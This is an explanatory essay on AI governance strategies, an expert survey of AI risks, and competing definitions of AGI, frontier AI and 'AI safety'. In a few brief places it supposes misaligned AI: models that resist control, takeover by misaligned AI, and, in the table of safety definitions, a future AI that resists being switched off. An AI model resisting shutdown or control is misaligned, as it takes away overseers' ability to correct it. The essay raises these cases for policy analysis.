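| Adaptation-enabling | Keep new institutions flexible | Institutions can change quickly enough | Companies use the flexibility to weaken the rules |
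| Network-building | Prepare talented people to advise leaders at a critical moment | Leaders will listen | Leaders decide in secret |
| Environment-shaping | Improve institutions, norms and tools generally | More competent societies will make better decisions about AI | Well-run countries handle AI no better than others |
| Containing | Delay AGI or prevent it | Countries can detect and stop violations | Cheaper training makes violations easy to hide |
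| System-changing | Change the world fundamentally first | Present systems cannot produce a good outcome | Existing governments manage dangerous AI well |
| Sceptical | Wait and see | Transformative AI is impossible, the long term is not a moral priority, or nobody can reliably shape it | AI transforms society, or early policies have lasting effects |
| Prioritarian | Work on other threats to humanity | Those threats are more certain, urgent or solvable | AI proves as dangerous, and the danger as easy to reduce |

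Evidence cannot refute some versions of these views. A sceptic who thinks the long-term future should not take moral priority could accept every forecast in the AI Futures Project's update and still work on something else.

Three of the perspectives (anticipatory, path-setting and adaptation-enabling) favour regulation, but they conflict in practice. A supporter of the anticipatory perspective would talk openly to politicians about AGI, while some supporters of path-setting would avoid the subject and concentrate on good rules for existing AI.

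Maas held his preferences weakly, and a date for AGI was not enough to determine them, because he also needed a view on how likely alignment was to succeed. By default he favoured a mixture of six perspectives, including the exploratory, prosaic engineering and path-setting ones. If AGI was coming extremely soon and the chances of aligning it were reasonably good, he would switch to anticipatory policies and pivotal engineering. If alignment was very unlikely to succeed, he would try to contain AI. He added that his background in governance and international law probably biased him towards regulation.

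### Nine strategic visions

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, is a report for policy staff from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It compares nine "strategic visions", which differ in how much governments do, how centralised AI development is and how rival countries treat one another. The comparison covers how feasible each vision is and how well it deals with three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war caused by competition over AI, and a small group using AI to gain excessive power. Researchers whose main concern is discrimination or privacy will find the report less useful.

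*Superintelligence Strategy* describes four positions that differ in these ways. Each depends on an assumption that events could disprove.

- **No restrictions.** Supporters treat AI like any other software and oppose limits on chip exports, which they fear would concentrate power. A massacre planned with a freely available model would count against them.
- **A voluntary halt.** Developers stop when AI becomes dangerous. This needs every great power to stand down, so it fails if one secretly continues.
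- **A government monopoly.** One state builds the most powerful AI first. It has to stay ahead of its rivals and keep control of what it builds, and evidence that advanced models resist control would weaken the case.
- **Deterrence.** *Superintelligence Strategy* itself favours a version of Cold War policy, in which states deter one another, keep dangerous AI from spreading and build up their own chip industries. Deterrence works only if states can see what their rivals are doing, so a successful secret project would count against it.

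In Delaney and colleagues' scheme, a researcher's answers to factual cruxes, such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change relations between states, help determine which vision they choose, which then determines the policies they support. Some policies are useful in nearly all the visions. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is one, presumably because most plans for controlling powerful AI fail if thieves can copy it.

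A larger US lead over China is more controversial. Delaney and colleagues find it less valuable in visions that try to preserve a balance of power. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* nevertheless includes extending the lead, on the grounds that it would buy time to manage risks and give the United States more influence in negotiations. "Low-regret" suggests a policy that is sensible whatever happens, but someone who thinks a large lead would frighten China into a reckless race could consider this one a serious mistake.

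### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan set out another position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced the research organisation STABL in November 2026. They sort views of AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing the technology down. Others take only the obstacles seriously and try to protect existing professions and rules from change.

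Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously and want to reform the institutions in between. For example, they ask how regulators could make drug testing faster and more efficient so that patients benefit sooner from drugs that AI helps discover.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to rely less on keeping AI out of the wrong hands and more on resilience, which they define as "the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm". Their main example is computer security, where software that anyone can download has outperformed unaided humans at finding security flaws for years. Defenders gained from it because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. For biological weapons, resilience would include screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

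By contrast, they think restrictions on access depend on a single barrier, which at best delays the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months and could fail if one discovery made training cheaper. They still accept some restrictions, because testing a model before release can give defenders time to prepare.

Their case depends on several claims that could be false. If companies kept a dangerous capability to themselves for years, restrictions would be much more useful. Attackers could also gain more from AI than defenders do. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this happened for a while in the early days of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Such a temporary advantage would matter more if the weapon were a virus that spreads between people. Their essay is about people misusing AI, and defences that work against human criminals may not work against a superhuman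 AI with aims of its own.

Kapoor and Narayanan, quoted in *Common Ground*, say recursive self-improvement would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. STABL plans to watch for it by giving AI agents open-ended research tasks. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers in the first tests. This result supports the thesis for now, but METR's finding that AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic is evidence against it.

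The most serious difficulty, which Kapoor and Narayanan raise themselves, is that resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of hospitals, schools and small businesses to improve their defences. They admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work, but they still prefer to fix ordinary policymaking, partly because the improvement would help with later technologies too. A critic can fairly ask how feasible each side's proposal is. In the first example, Ana and Ben assumed that a resilience campaign would certainly succeed. If Ben gave it only a 40 per cent chance, he would expect it to reduce the risk by 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 point, which is less than the 1.2 points he expected from a slowdown, so he would favour the slowdown instead.

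### Whether the field needs to agree

Maas separates three things that people tend to run together when they complain that AI governance has no strategy.

- **Strategic clarity** is a well-founded account of how actions taken now would lead to a good outcome.
- **Strategic consensus** means that almost everyone in the field accepts the same account.
- **Strategic coherence** means that different groups' projects do not badly undermine one another.

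A field could have consensus without clarity if everyone adopted the same poorly reasoned plan. It could also have coherence without consensus if one group worked on cybersecurity and another on alignment, for different reasons, without getting in each other's way.

Consensus would let a small field concentrate its people and money and would spare politicians contradictory advice. But if everyone backs one plan and its main assumption is wrong, nobody has prepared an alternative. One reader of Maas's introduction identified with 10 of the 15 perspectives and thought the field should "more or less do all of these". Another replied that nobody would give them all equal weight. Maas thought a portfolio of approaches was probably better than consensus while so much remained uncertain, but that the case for it would weaken as people became more confident about what was coming.

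He also pointed out that some approaches clash. If some researchers publicly help one American company win the AI race, Chinese officials have less reason to trust others in the field who propose a joint programme. The projects in a portfolio therefore need to avoid undermining each other. Funders also need to know what each project assumes, because ten projects that all depend on slow AI progress would all fail if progress were fast. If those two conditions are met, a portfolio is better than a consensus for now, because researchers still disagree too much about the facts for any consensus to be justified.

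### What 272 experts worry about

The survey by Saeri and colleagues shows how widely priorities vary. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds were in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed them all. They came from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries, though 79 per cent were from Europe or North America.

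The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI with dangerous capabilities. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody took extra measures against AI's risks, then assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. Without extra measures, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the risks. With them, the average stayed above 10 per cent for five risks and did not fall below 5 per cent for any.

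These numbers aren't directly comparable with the forecasts of extinction, because a loss of just over $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. The panel may also have been unusually worried, since some experts volunteered and all of them rated risks in their own specialities. The averages are therefore more useful for comparing risks than for forecasting them.

The five most severe risks scored almost the same, between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers tied at 3.49, although experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe and competition 16.6 per cent. A government would rank the two equally if it cared about average harm, but would put dangerous capabilities first if it cared about the worst case.

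When all the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them, no risk came close to a majority.

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received about 12.5 per cent, so the leading concern was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance. Concern also did not always follow severity. Relying too heavily on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth for severity. Experts may have been thinking about harms that the scale did not capture, or about risks outside their speciality that had been in the news.

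Saeri and colleagues consider disagreement about who is vulnerable to a risk largely empirical, so better evidence could in principle settle it. When judging severity, experts differed most about the chance of a catastrophe, for which history offers little guidance. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about who is responsible for dealing with a risk as "largely normative". For example, experts might agree about how a supplier of computing power contributed to an accident and still disagree about whether to blame a company so far from the immediate cause.

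That label may overstate the role of values. The survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence, and asked for a single score. An expert who thinks a chip supplier could easily prevent an accident but has no duty to do so might give it a 2 or a 4, depending on which part of the definition seemed most important. Two experts could therefore agree about the supplier's abilities and duties and still give different scores.

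The study also did not cover which measures would work, whether anyone could introduce them or what they would cost, all of which affect priorities. It gave no details of even the "pragmatic" measures, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing and another a voluntary code. The panel's members could have agreed completely about all 24 risks and still recommended opposite policies.

The item on AI welfare, the possibility that people might harm AI systems, caused the most confusion. The scale of harm covered people, property and institutions but not AI. The instructions told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate", which many found difficult. When they rated responsibility, some considered harm to AI systems and others considered harm to humans. A low severity score could mean that an expert thought AI could not suffer, or that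 the scale did not cover its suffering. Saeri and colleagues left the item out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat its low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

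## What the main names for advanced AI mean

The survey's instructions were loose enough that some of the experts who rated AI welfare were in effect answering different questions. The names for advanced AI are open to even more interpretations. In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Maas collected 101 definitions of 69 terms and sorted them into four families.

Definitions by form describe what a system is like, such as whether it matches human intelligence or can take on any kind of task. AGI and superintelligence are usually defined this way. These terms are familiar and apply however engineers build the system, but something as broad as general intelligence is hard to test for.

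Some definitions describe advanced AI by its route of development, or how engineers would build it. Maas counted 11 routes, including whole-brain emulation (copying a brain in software) and scaling (giving existing methods more computing power and data). The route matters for policy. If scaling works, governments can keep track of who has the chips, but if advanced AI needs a new scientific idea, a small team with few chips could build it suddenly.

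Some definitions of advanced AI depend only on how much it changes society. They make it easy to compare AI with steam power or electricity, but people may be able to apply them only in hindsight.

Definitions based on dangerous capabilities cover systems that can do a particular kind of harm, such as designing biological weapons, however limited they are otherwise. Maas considered these definitions the most promising for regulation. They can only include dangers that people have already thought of.

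The same term can belong to several families. "Frontier AI" is route-based if it means models that took a certain amount of computing power to train, and danger-based if it means models that could threaten public safety. Terms overlap like this partly because people define AI for different purposes. An engineer wants a target to build towards, a social scientist wants to study effects, and a regulator needs to know which companies have to obey a rule.

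### Artificial general intelligence

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article about military technology. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently came up with the same term in 2001. Legg meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, but this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

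A Google DeepMind team that included Legg later tried to fill those gaps. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine definitions and drew up principles for a better one. Under these principles, a system should qualify as AGI based on what it can do, regardless of how it works inside or whether anyone deploys it. It should be able to learn new skills but shouldn't need a robot body. The team then replaced the single threshold with a scale.

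| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Earlier definitions that roughly match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's 2023 claim that language models were already AGI |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg's, and many others |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | |
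| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's, which is about replacing human labour |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | |

The percentiles compare AI with people who have the skill in question, so an AI's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are fluent in English. Some disputes are easy to restate using the scale's levels. Someone who said in 2023 that AGI had arrived and someone who said it was far off could both be right if the first meant level 1 and the second meant level 4.

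But "most" is a loose requirement. A system could reach the 50th percentile on 51 tasks out of 100, fail the other 49 completely and still count as Competent. The scale also treats every system as either narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

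### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test, in which AGI has to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores systems on ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 per cent, and a system that scores 100 per cent is AGI.

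| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

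Each ability is split into parts that are scored separately. For storing memories, a system can earn 4 points for linking new information, 3 for remembering things such as stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. Graders work through the tasks by hand and can use whatever tests are best at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two graders could give the same model different scores.

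*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the ability scores lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with zero for storing memories and perfect scores for everything else would get 90 per cent despite having a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities. They also accept that other weightings could be reasonable. If storing memories counted for 30 per cent and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 per cent to about 44 per cent (57/90 × 70).

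A score of 100 per cent is also harder to reach than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, because it requires mastering all ten areas, which many people with degrees have not done.

In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed another test. Burnell and colleagues, who included Morris and Legg, thought that earlier efforts missed parts of human cognition and lacked good comparisons with people. They listed ten faculties of their own, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). They would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, then report what share of people each system beats at each faculty. This comparison group is less demanding than the one in *Levels of AGI*, because a system that writes software better than most adults may still be worse than most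 programmers.

The two tests also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search and very long prompts as workarounds that can hide a poor memory. A product that keeps notes on its users and looks them up could therefore score well on memory in one test and badly in the other, although everyone agrees about what it does.

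### AGI as economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", though OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly used a profit target instead. The charter's definition measures something that matters to anyone with a job. But Morris and colleagues pointed out that some parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. A company might also keep a capable system off the market for legal or ethical reasons, and the system's economic value would then never appear.

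Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They called it a category error to test an AI system in a laboratory for this kind of AGI, because the definition describes the state of the world. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. Also, when AI makes a task cheap, the task loses value and people move to tasks AI cannot yet do, so AI could keep improving without ever outperforming humans at *most* valuable work.

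Some forecasters fix the list of jobs in advance so that the threshold doesn't shift as jobs change. Aguilera Briones (2026) reports in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that one threshold they use is whether AI could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs of 2025, even if employers don't adopt it. It is still hard to prove that AI could do a job that nobody has let it do.

### How current models are classed

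In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1. They rated the models Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but below Competent at most tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reports the same level for models from about 2024.

The leading models of late 2026 seem to have no published level or AGI score. The project page for *A Definition of AGI* gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Level 2 now looks plausible for the leading models. Mathematics was one of the weaknesses that kept the 2023 models at level 1, and Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-5 full marks for it. But confirming level 2 would take a broad set of tests, and in March 2026 Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing ones, especially for learning, attention and social cognition.

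Aguilera Briones used several definitions of AGI to test the claim that existing AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under a definition that accepts good performance on whatever tasks the claimant chooses. It failed on the DeepMind scale and the AGI score, and it couldn't be judged under the economic definition without evidence about jobs. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is more useful for showing how definitions change the answer than for assessing today's models.

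The claim also failed by the standard of the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. His ARC-AGI tests use unfamiliar puzzles that people find easy. In 2025 the best competition entry solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles in the second version.

Even a perfect score would not make a system AGI by Chollet's own standard, because people might still be able to create another test that is easy for humans and impossible for AI. He has said that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create such tests, as Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*.

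### General-purpose, frontier, transformative and superintelligent AI

**General-purpose AI** sounds almost the same as AGI but requires much less of a system. The term became prominent through the EU AI Act. A 2023 draft of the Act covered systems that could be adapted to many uses they were not specifically designed for. Another definition that Maas collected requires AI to handle a variety of "distinct valuable tasks, including some for which it was not specifically trained". Both definitions require breadth but no particular level of skill, so GPT-4 qualifies, as would any future AGI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, came to regret the name AGI because a system can be general without being highly skilled. He said GPT-3 was already general, but nobody wanted to call it AGI because it lacked human-level competence.

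"Foundation model", the closest alternative to "general-purpose AI", means a model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. The two terms mostly cover the same systems, but "general-purpose AI" describes only what people can use a system for, while "foundation model" also describes how developers made it.

**Frontier AI** became a common term in 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed the Frontier Model Forum and the UK government chose the term for its AI Safety Summit. It has at least three meanings:

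- In the relative sense, frontier models "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model leaves the frontier when better ones overtake it.
- In the danger sense, which Markus Anderljung and colleagues used in 2023, they are highly capable foundation models that might have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". A dangerous model stays in this category however old it gets.
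- In the computing sense, they are models whose training took more than a certain number of calculations. One proposal put the line at 10²⁶ and another at 2 × 10²⁴, which is 50 times lower.

Some researchers prefer the term "highly capable foundation model", because a model that can cause serious harm can still do so after a better one comes out.

**Transformative AI** is Holden Karnofsky's 2016 term for AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial ...". The definition is based on effects, so many narrow systems could together be transformative without any of them qualifying as AGI, the closest competing term. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 forum post, quotes a governance specialist who complained that people sometimes use the term for one AI system and sometimes for a general state of affairs.

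In 2020 Ajeya Cotra made Karnofsky's definition more precise by defining transformative AI as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming that people use it wherever it is profitable. The world economy grows by about 3 per cent a year, so her definition requires growth of about 30 per cent. She later explained that AI able to produce such growth would count even if governments used it for military advantage instead. Her definition could exclude AI that Karnofsky's includes, such as AI that wiped out humanity but could never have sped up economic growth.

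**Superintelligence** is most associated with Nick Bostrom, who used it in 2014 for an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The closest alternative is level 5 on the DeepMind scale, which requires AI to outperform everyone, but not necessarily by a wide margin. In 2023 OpenAI used "superintelligence" to mean AI that surpasses experts in most fields and gets as much done as one of today's largest corporations. By that standard, the number of copies running could matter as well as their intelligence, since one copy of a brilliant AI would do far less work than a million.

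### Three test cases

Three imaginary systems show how little these terms overlap.

- The **leading model** is a general model of late 2026. It writes software, proves theorems and is good enough at hacking to shut down a hospital's computers.
- The **virus designer** is a specialised biology program. It can design a virus that would cause a pandemic, and it can do nothing else.
- The **cheap assistant** handles letters, bookings and forms about as well as an unskilled person. It is far behind the best models, but it costs almost nothing and nearly every business and household uses it.

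| Term | Leading model | Virus designer | Cheap assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (level 2) | Possibly, but nobody has run a full test | No, it does only one task | No, it is less able than skilled adults |
| AGI (100% score) | Unknown, and it would need a good long-term memory | No, it lacks most of the ten abilities | No, it is not proficient enough |
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Probably not, since people still do much valuable work better | No | No |
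| Transformative AI (Karnofsky) | Not so far | Only if its use changed the world on that scale | Yes, if its combined effects rivalled the industrial revolution |
| Transformative AI (Cotra) | Not on present evidence | No | Only if it could make growth ten times faster |
| Frontier AI (relative) | Yes | No, it lacks the range of the best models | No |
| Frontier AI (danger) | Yes, because of its hacking | No, it is dangerous but not a broad foundation model | No |
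| General-purpose AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Superintelligence | No, it does not far surpass people at nearly everything | No, it is superhuman in one field at most | No |

The virus designer could kill more people than the other two, but none of the five terms clearly includes it. It might count as transformative AI, but only after it had caused a disaster. Even the danger-based definition of frontier AI leaves it out, because that definition covers only broad foundation models. A researcher who says she works on "risks from frontier AI" could therefore overlook this system.

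Hendrycks and colleagues define a separate category for such systems, "Pandemic AI", and point out that it could arrive before AGI. But their definition requires AI that can "engineer and produce" a pathogen, so the virus designer might fall outside this category too if it needs a human laboratory to make the virus.

The cheap assistant, by contrast, is far from the frontier but could change more people's lives than the leading model does. A researcher studying transformative AI has good reason to look at it, while one studying frontier AI does not. Both could be right about which systems matter for their own subject and still misunderstand each other when they discuss "advanced AI".

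### Whether to keep the word "AGI"

AGI has so many meanings that some researchers write better definitions of it, while others would rather do without the term. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the AI research community to stop treating AGI as its guiding goal, and they describe six "traps" that discussing AGI makes worse.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see several problems with making AGI the goal of AI research. They argue that people who share the word wrongly assume they share an aim, and that the goal is so vague that claims of progress towards it are hard to refute, which leads to bad science. They also think researchers present the choice of what counts as intelligence as purely technical when it depends on values, and that the field often adopts goals because of money and fashion. The word "general" lets developers put off deciding what a tool is for. AGI research also needs so much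 computing power that a few large companies set its aims, while other disciplines and most of the people affected have little say. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals instead of one, and giving outsiders a larger role in choosing them.

They consider the obvious reply, defining AGI better. They accept that Morris and colleagues made some of the hidden disagreements explicit, and they allow that others could do more. But they think people want AGI as a goal because it unites the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also argue that even a perfect definition would not remove the word's associations, so people could still attach utopias and nightmares to it and then ask for money or power.

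The first argument is a good reason for research funders not to organise everything around AGI, but not for a forecaster or a regulator to avoid the word. The second applies to everyone, but a popular replacement would probably pick up the same associations. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, already says "powerful AI" instead, but the new name did not make the concept clearer. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that his description mixes what a system can do, such as proving theorems, with what people allow it to do, such as ordering materials.

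Narayanan and Kapoor object to the concept of AGI for policy reasons as well as research ones. They argue that no particular level of ability is special, and they expect AI's effects to depend on decades of adoption and on how much control people give it. They therefore expect AGI to differ from the atomic bomb, to which people often compare it. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had exploded, and it affected the war at once. If a company announced that it had built AGI, they argue, businesses would not learn from the announcement how to plan, and governments would not learn what to do.

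This is a strong argument against any law or strategy that waits for AGI. It is a weaker argument against measuring progress towards AGI, since a test can be informative without marking a sudden change. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, say that their score does not directly predict automation. Narayanan and Kapoor do want early warning of recursive self-improvement, one possible source of sudden change, but they say definitions of AGI would not provide it, because AGI could exist without rapid self-improvement, or the reverse. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish the two, using "Recursive AI" for a system that can do all AI research and development without people.

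Maas offers another defence of the word, comparing it to "the environment". Environmental policy is a meaningful field even though nobody has settled exactly what "the environment" includes, so people can also have a useful debate about AGI without an agreed definition. The comparison works less well for legal duties than for the name of a subject, because environmental laws usually limit particular substances. A factory owner can keep mercury out of a river without knowing exactly what "the environment" includes. Maas accepts this limit, and warns that rules written around broad terms such as AGI could easily cover too many systems or too few.

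He also gives a democratic reason to keep the word "AGI". Several leading companies say they are trying to build it. Even people who think the companies will fail can reasonably ask whether society wants them to try, and it is easier to hold the companies to account using their own term. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues should find this hard to dismiss, because they too want the public to have more say in what AI research is for.

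## Why agreed definitions are hard to reach

Maas collected 101 definitions in 2023, and researchers have proposed more since then without settling on any of them. Perhaps nobody has found the right wording yet. A more pessimistic view is that better wording would not be enough, for four reasons:

- People define AI for different purposes.
- AI keeps changing, so definitions go out of date.
- Some terms express approval or alarm, so anyone who defines them takes a side.
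- Definitions help decide who gets money, who has legal duties and whose work gets attention.

If this view is right, people could understand one another perfectly and still fail to agree on a definition. All four claims have some truth to them, but some explain more than others.

### Different purposes

Maas's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* distinguishes between defining AI to build it, to study it and to regulate it. The definition people choose can change what they conclude. Among the studies it reviews, Murdick and colleagues found that the definition of AI research affects which statistics people use to compare countries, and so which country seems to be ahead. Krafft and colleagues found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by its resemblance to human performance. They suggested that the policymakers' approach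 could steer policy towards future threats. An official who thinks of AI as a machine that reasons like a person may overlook a simple program that already decides who receives welfare payments.

Different purposes explain why a term has many definitions, but not why people argue over them, since people with different purposes can use different definitions. For example, botanists class the tomato as a fruit. In 1893 the US Supreme Court classed it as a vegetable under a tariff law, because that is what people ordinarily call it, and botanists continued to class it as a fruit.

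Disputes over definitions tend to start when one word has to serve several purposes. Courts in many countries give the words in a law their ordinary meaning, so Maas warns that a judge might not read "frontier AI" as specialists do. Specialists who want a law to work therefore have a reason to care how everyone else uses the term.

### A moving target

OpenAI once thought of AGI as a single moment when its systems would become world-changing. In March 2025, according to the news site The Decoder, it began describing the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". Late that year its head, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had barely noticed. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that he now talks about superintelligence instead. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, preferred to wait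 until the world economy grew by 10 per cent before saying that AGI had arrived.

The meaning of "AI safety" has changed too. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) described a young research community formed around the fear that AI could endanger society and escape its makers' control. The field now also includes tests of existing models and proposals for regulation.

However, a definition can stay clear while the technology changes. "A model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations" will mean the same thing in 2050, even if phones can train such models by then and people have lost interest in the threshold. Technical change forces people to revise their definitions from time to time, but it doesn't stop them from agreeing on one today. It also doesn't explain why Altman and Nadella chose such different standards when they were looking at the same models in the same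 year.

### Words that praise

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that some concepts, including art, democracy and social justice, involve their users in "endless disputes about their proper uses". People who argue about whether a picture is in oils or tempera agree about what those words mean, but people who argue about whether it is a work of art often disagree about what "work of art" means. In Gallie's view, both sides of such a dispute have respectable arguments and evidence, but no argument can settle it.

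According to Gallie, such a concept has these features:

- It credits something with a valued achievement.
- The achievement has several parts, and people can reasonably rank them differently. Democracy, for example, could mainly mean the power to remove a government, an equal chance of holding office, or active participation in politics.
- What counts as an achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
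- Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word and has some understanding of their criteria.

Gallie saw that people who had simply confused two ideas could also meet these conditions, so he added two more. The rival users must all look back to a shared model whose authority they accept, as many democratic movements look back to the French Revolution. It must also be plausible that their competition helps to sustain or develop that model's achievement.

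He illustrated this with an imaginary sport in which teams bowl at targets, nobody keeps score, and the team that plays best is the champion. One team bowls for speed and another for accuracy, and each team's supporters call it the champion. The supporters have a genuine dispute because every team learned the game by imitating the same admired players. Without that shared example, the teams might only be playing different games.

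"AI safety" meets most of these conditions. Nearly everyone values safety, people rank its parts differently, and new systems bring new dangers. It is harder to find an example that all researchers take as their model. Researchers who worry about AI escaping control often look back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, while researchers who study bias are more likely to look back to early tests of discrimination in face-analysis software. The two groups may therefore be using different concepts, in which case they could follow Chalmers's advice and talk about "safety 1" and "safety 2". That would end any misunderstanding, but both groups would still want the word "safety" for their own concept, because ministers and funders use it.

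### Broad and narrow "AI safety"

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition. Under their "Safety Conception", a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked but use narrower ones in practice. In their view, researchers often reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems, and some treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that tries to prevent accidents in complex systems.

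Some of the definitions that Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite in support of the Safety Conception are narrower than theirs. For example, Amodei and colleagues wrote in an influential 2016 research agenda about "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design, which leaves out intentional harm. The table applies three definitions to research on four invented problems.

| Research on | Catastrophes from future AI | Unintended harmful behaviour | Any harm from AI |
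|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software that has learned to reject women | No | Yes | Yes |
| Police cameras that identify protesters, as the government intended | No | No | Yes |
| A future AI that resists being switched off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terrorists who design a virus with a future AI | Yes | Only if the developer meant it to refuse | Yes |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of "AI safety" would be best to have, rather than what the term already means. Philosophers call this approach conceptual engineering. They argue that the boundary of a field affects who works together, what researchers have to read and whom politicians treat as experts. Under the broad definition, people who study discrimination and privacy would take part in political discussions of AI safety, and funders would judge each project on its merits.

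A defender of the narrow definition could argue that specialisation isn't arbitrary, since a heart journal has good reason to reject a paper about broken legs. But heart specialists don't call their field "medicine", and Harding and Kirk-Giannini could fairly object to one part of AI safety taking the name of the whole. The argument for specialisation is stronger against their claim that a broad field would reduce harm more effectively, because a government worried about engineered viruses needs people who understand them, and a broad label doesn't help it find any. Whether the broad definition would prevent more harm depends partly on facts and partly on how someone compares discrimination today with a small chance of millions of deaths.

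### The renamed institutes

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

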